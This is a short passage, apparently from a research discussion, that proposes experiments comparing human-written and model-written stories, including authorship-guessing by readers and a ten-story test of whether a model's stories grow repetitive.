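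Trained and general readers should judge separately, because they disagreed sharply in the earlier studies. One group of readers could choose the better story while another guesses whether a person or a model wrote each one. Comparing their answers would show whether readers simply prefer the stories they think a person wrote.

To test variety, each reader could receive ten stories by one author or one model and say after each how much they want to read another. A model might score higher than an author after the first story but lower after the tenth, once readers notice that all its stories end the same way, for example with someone looking out of a window.
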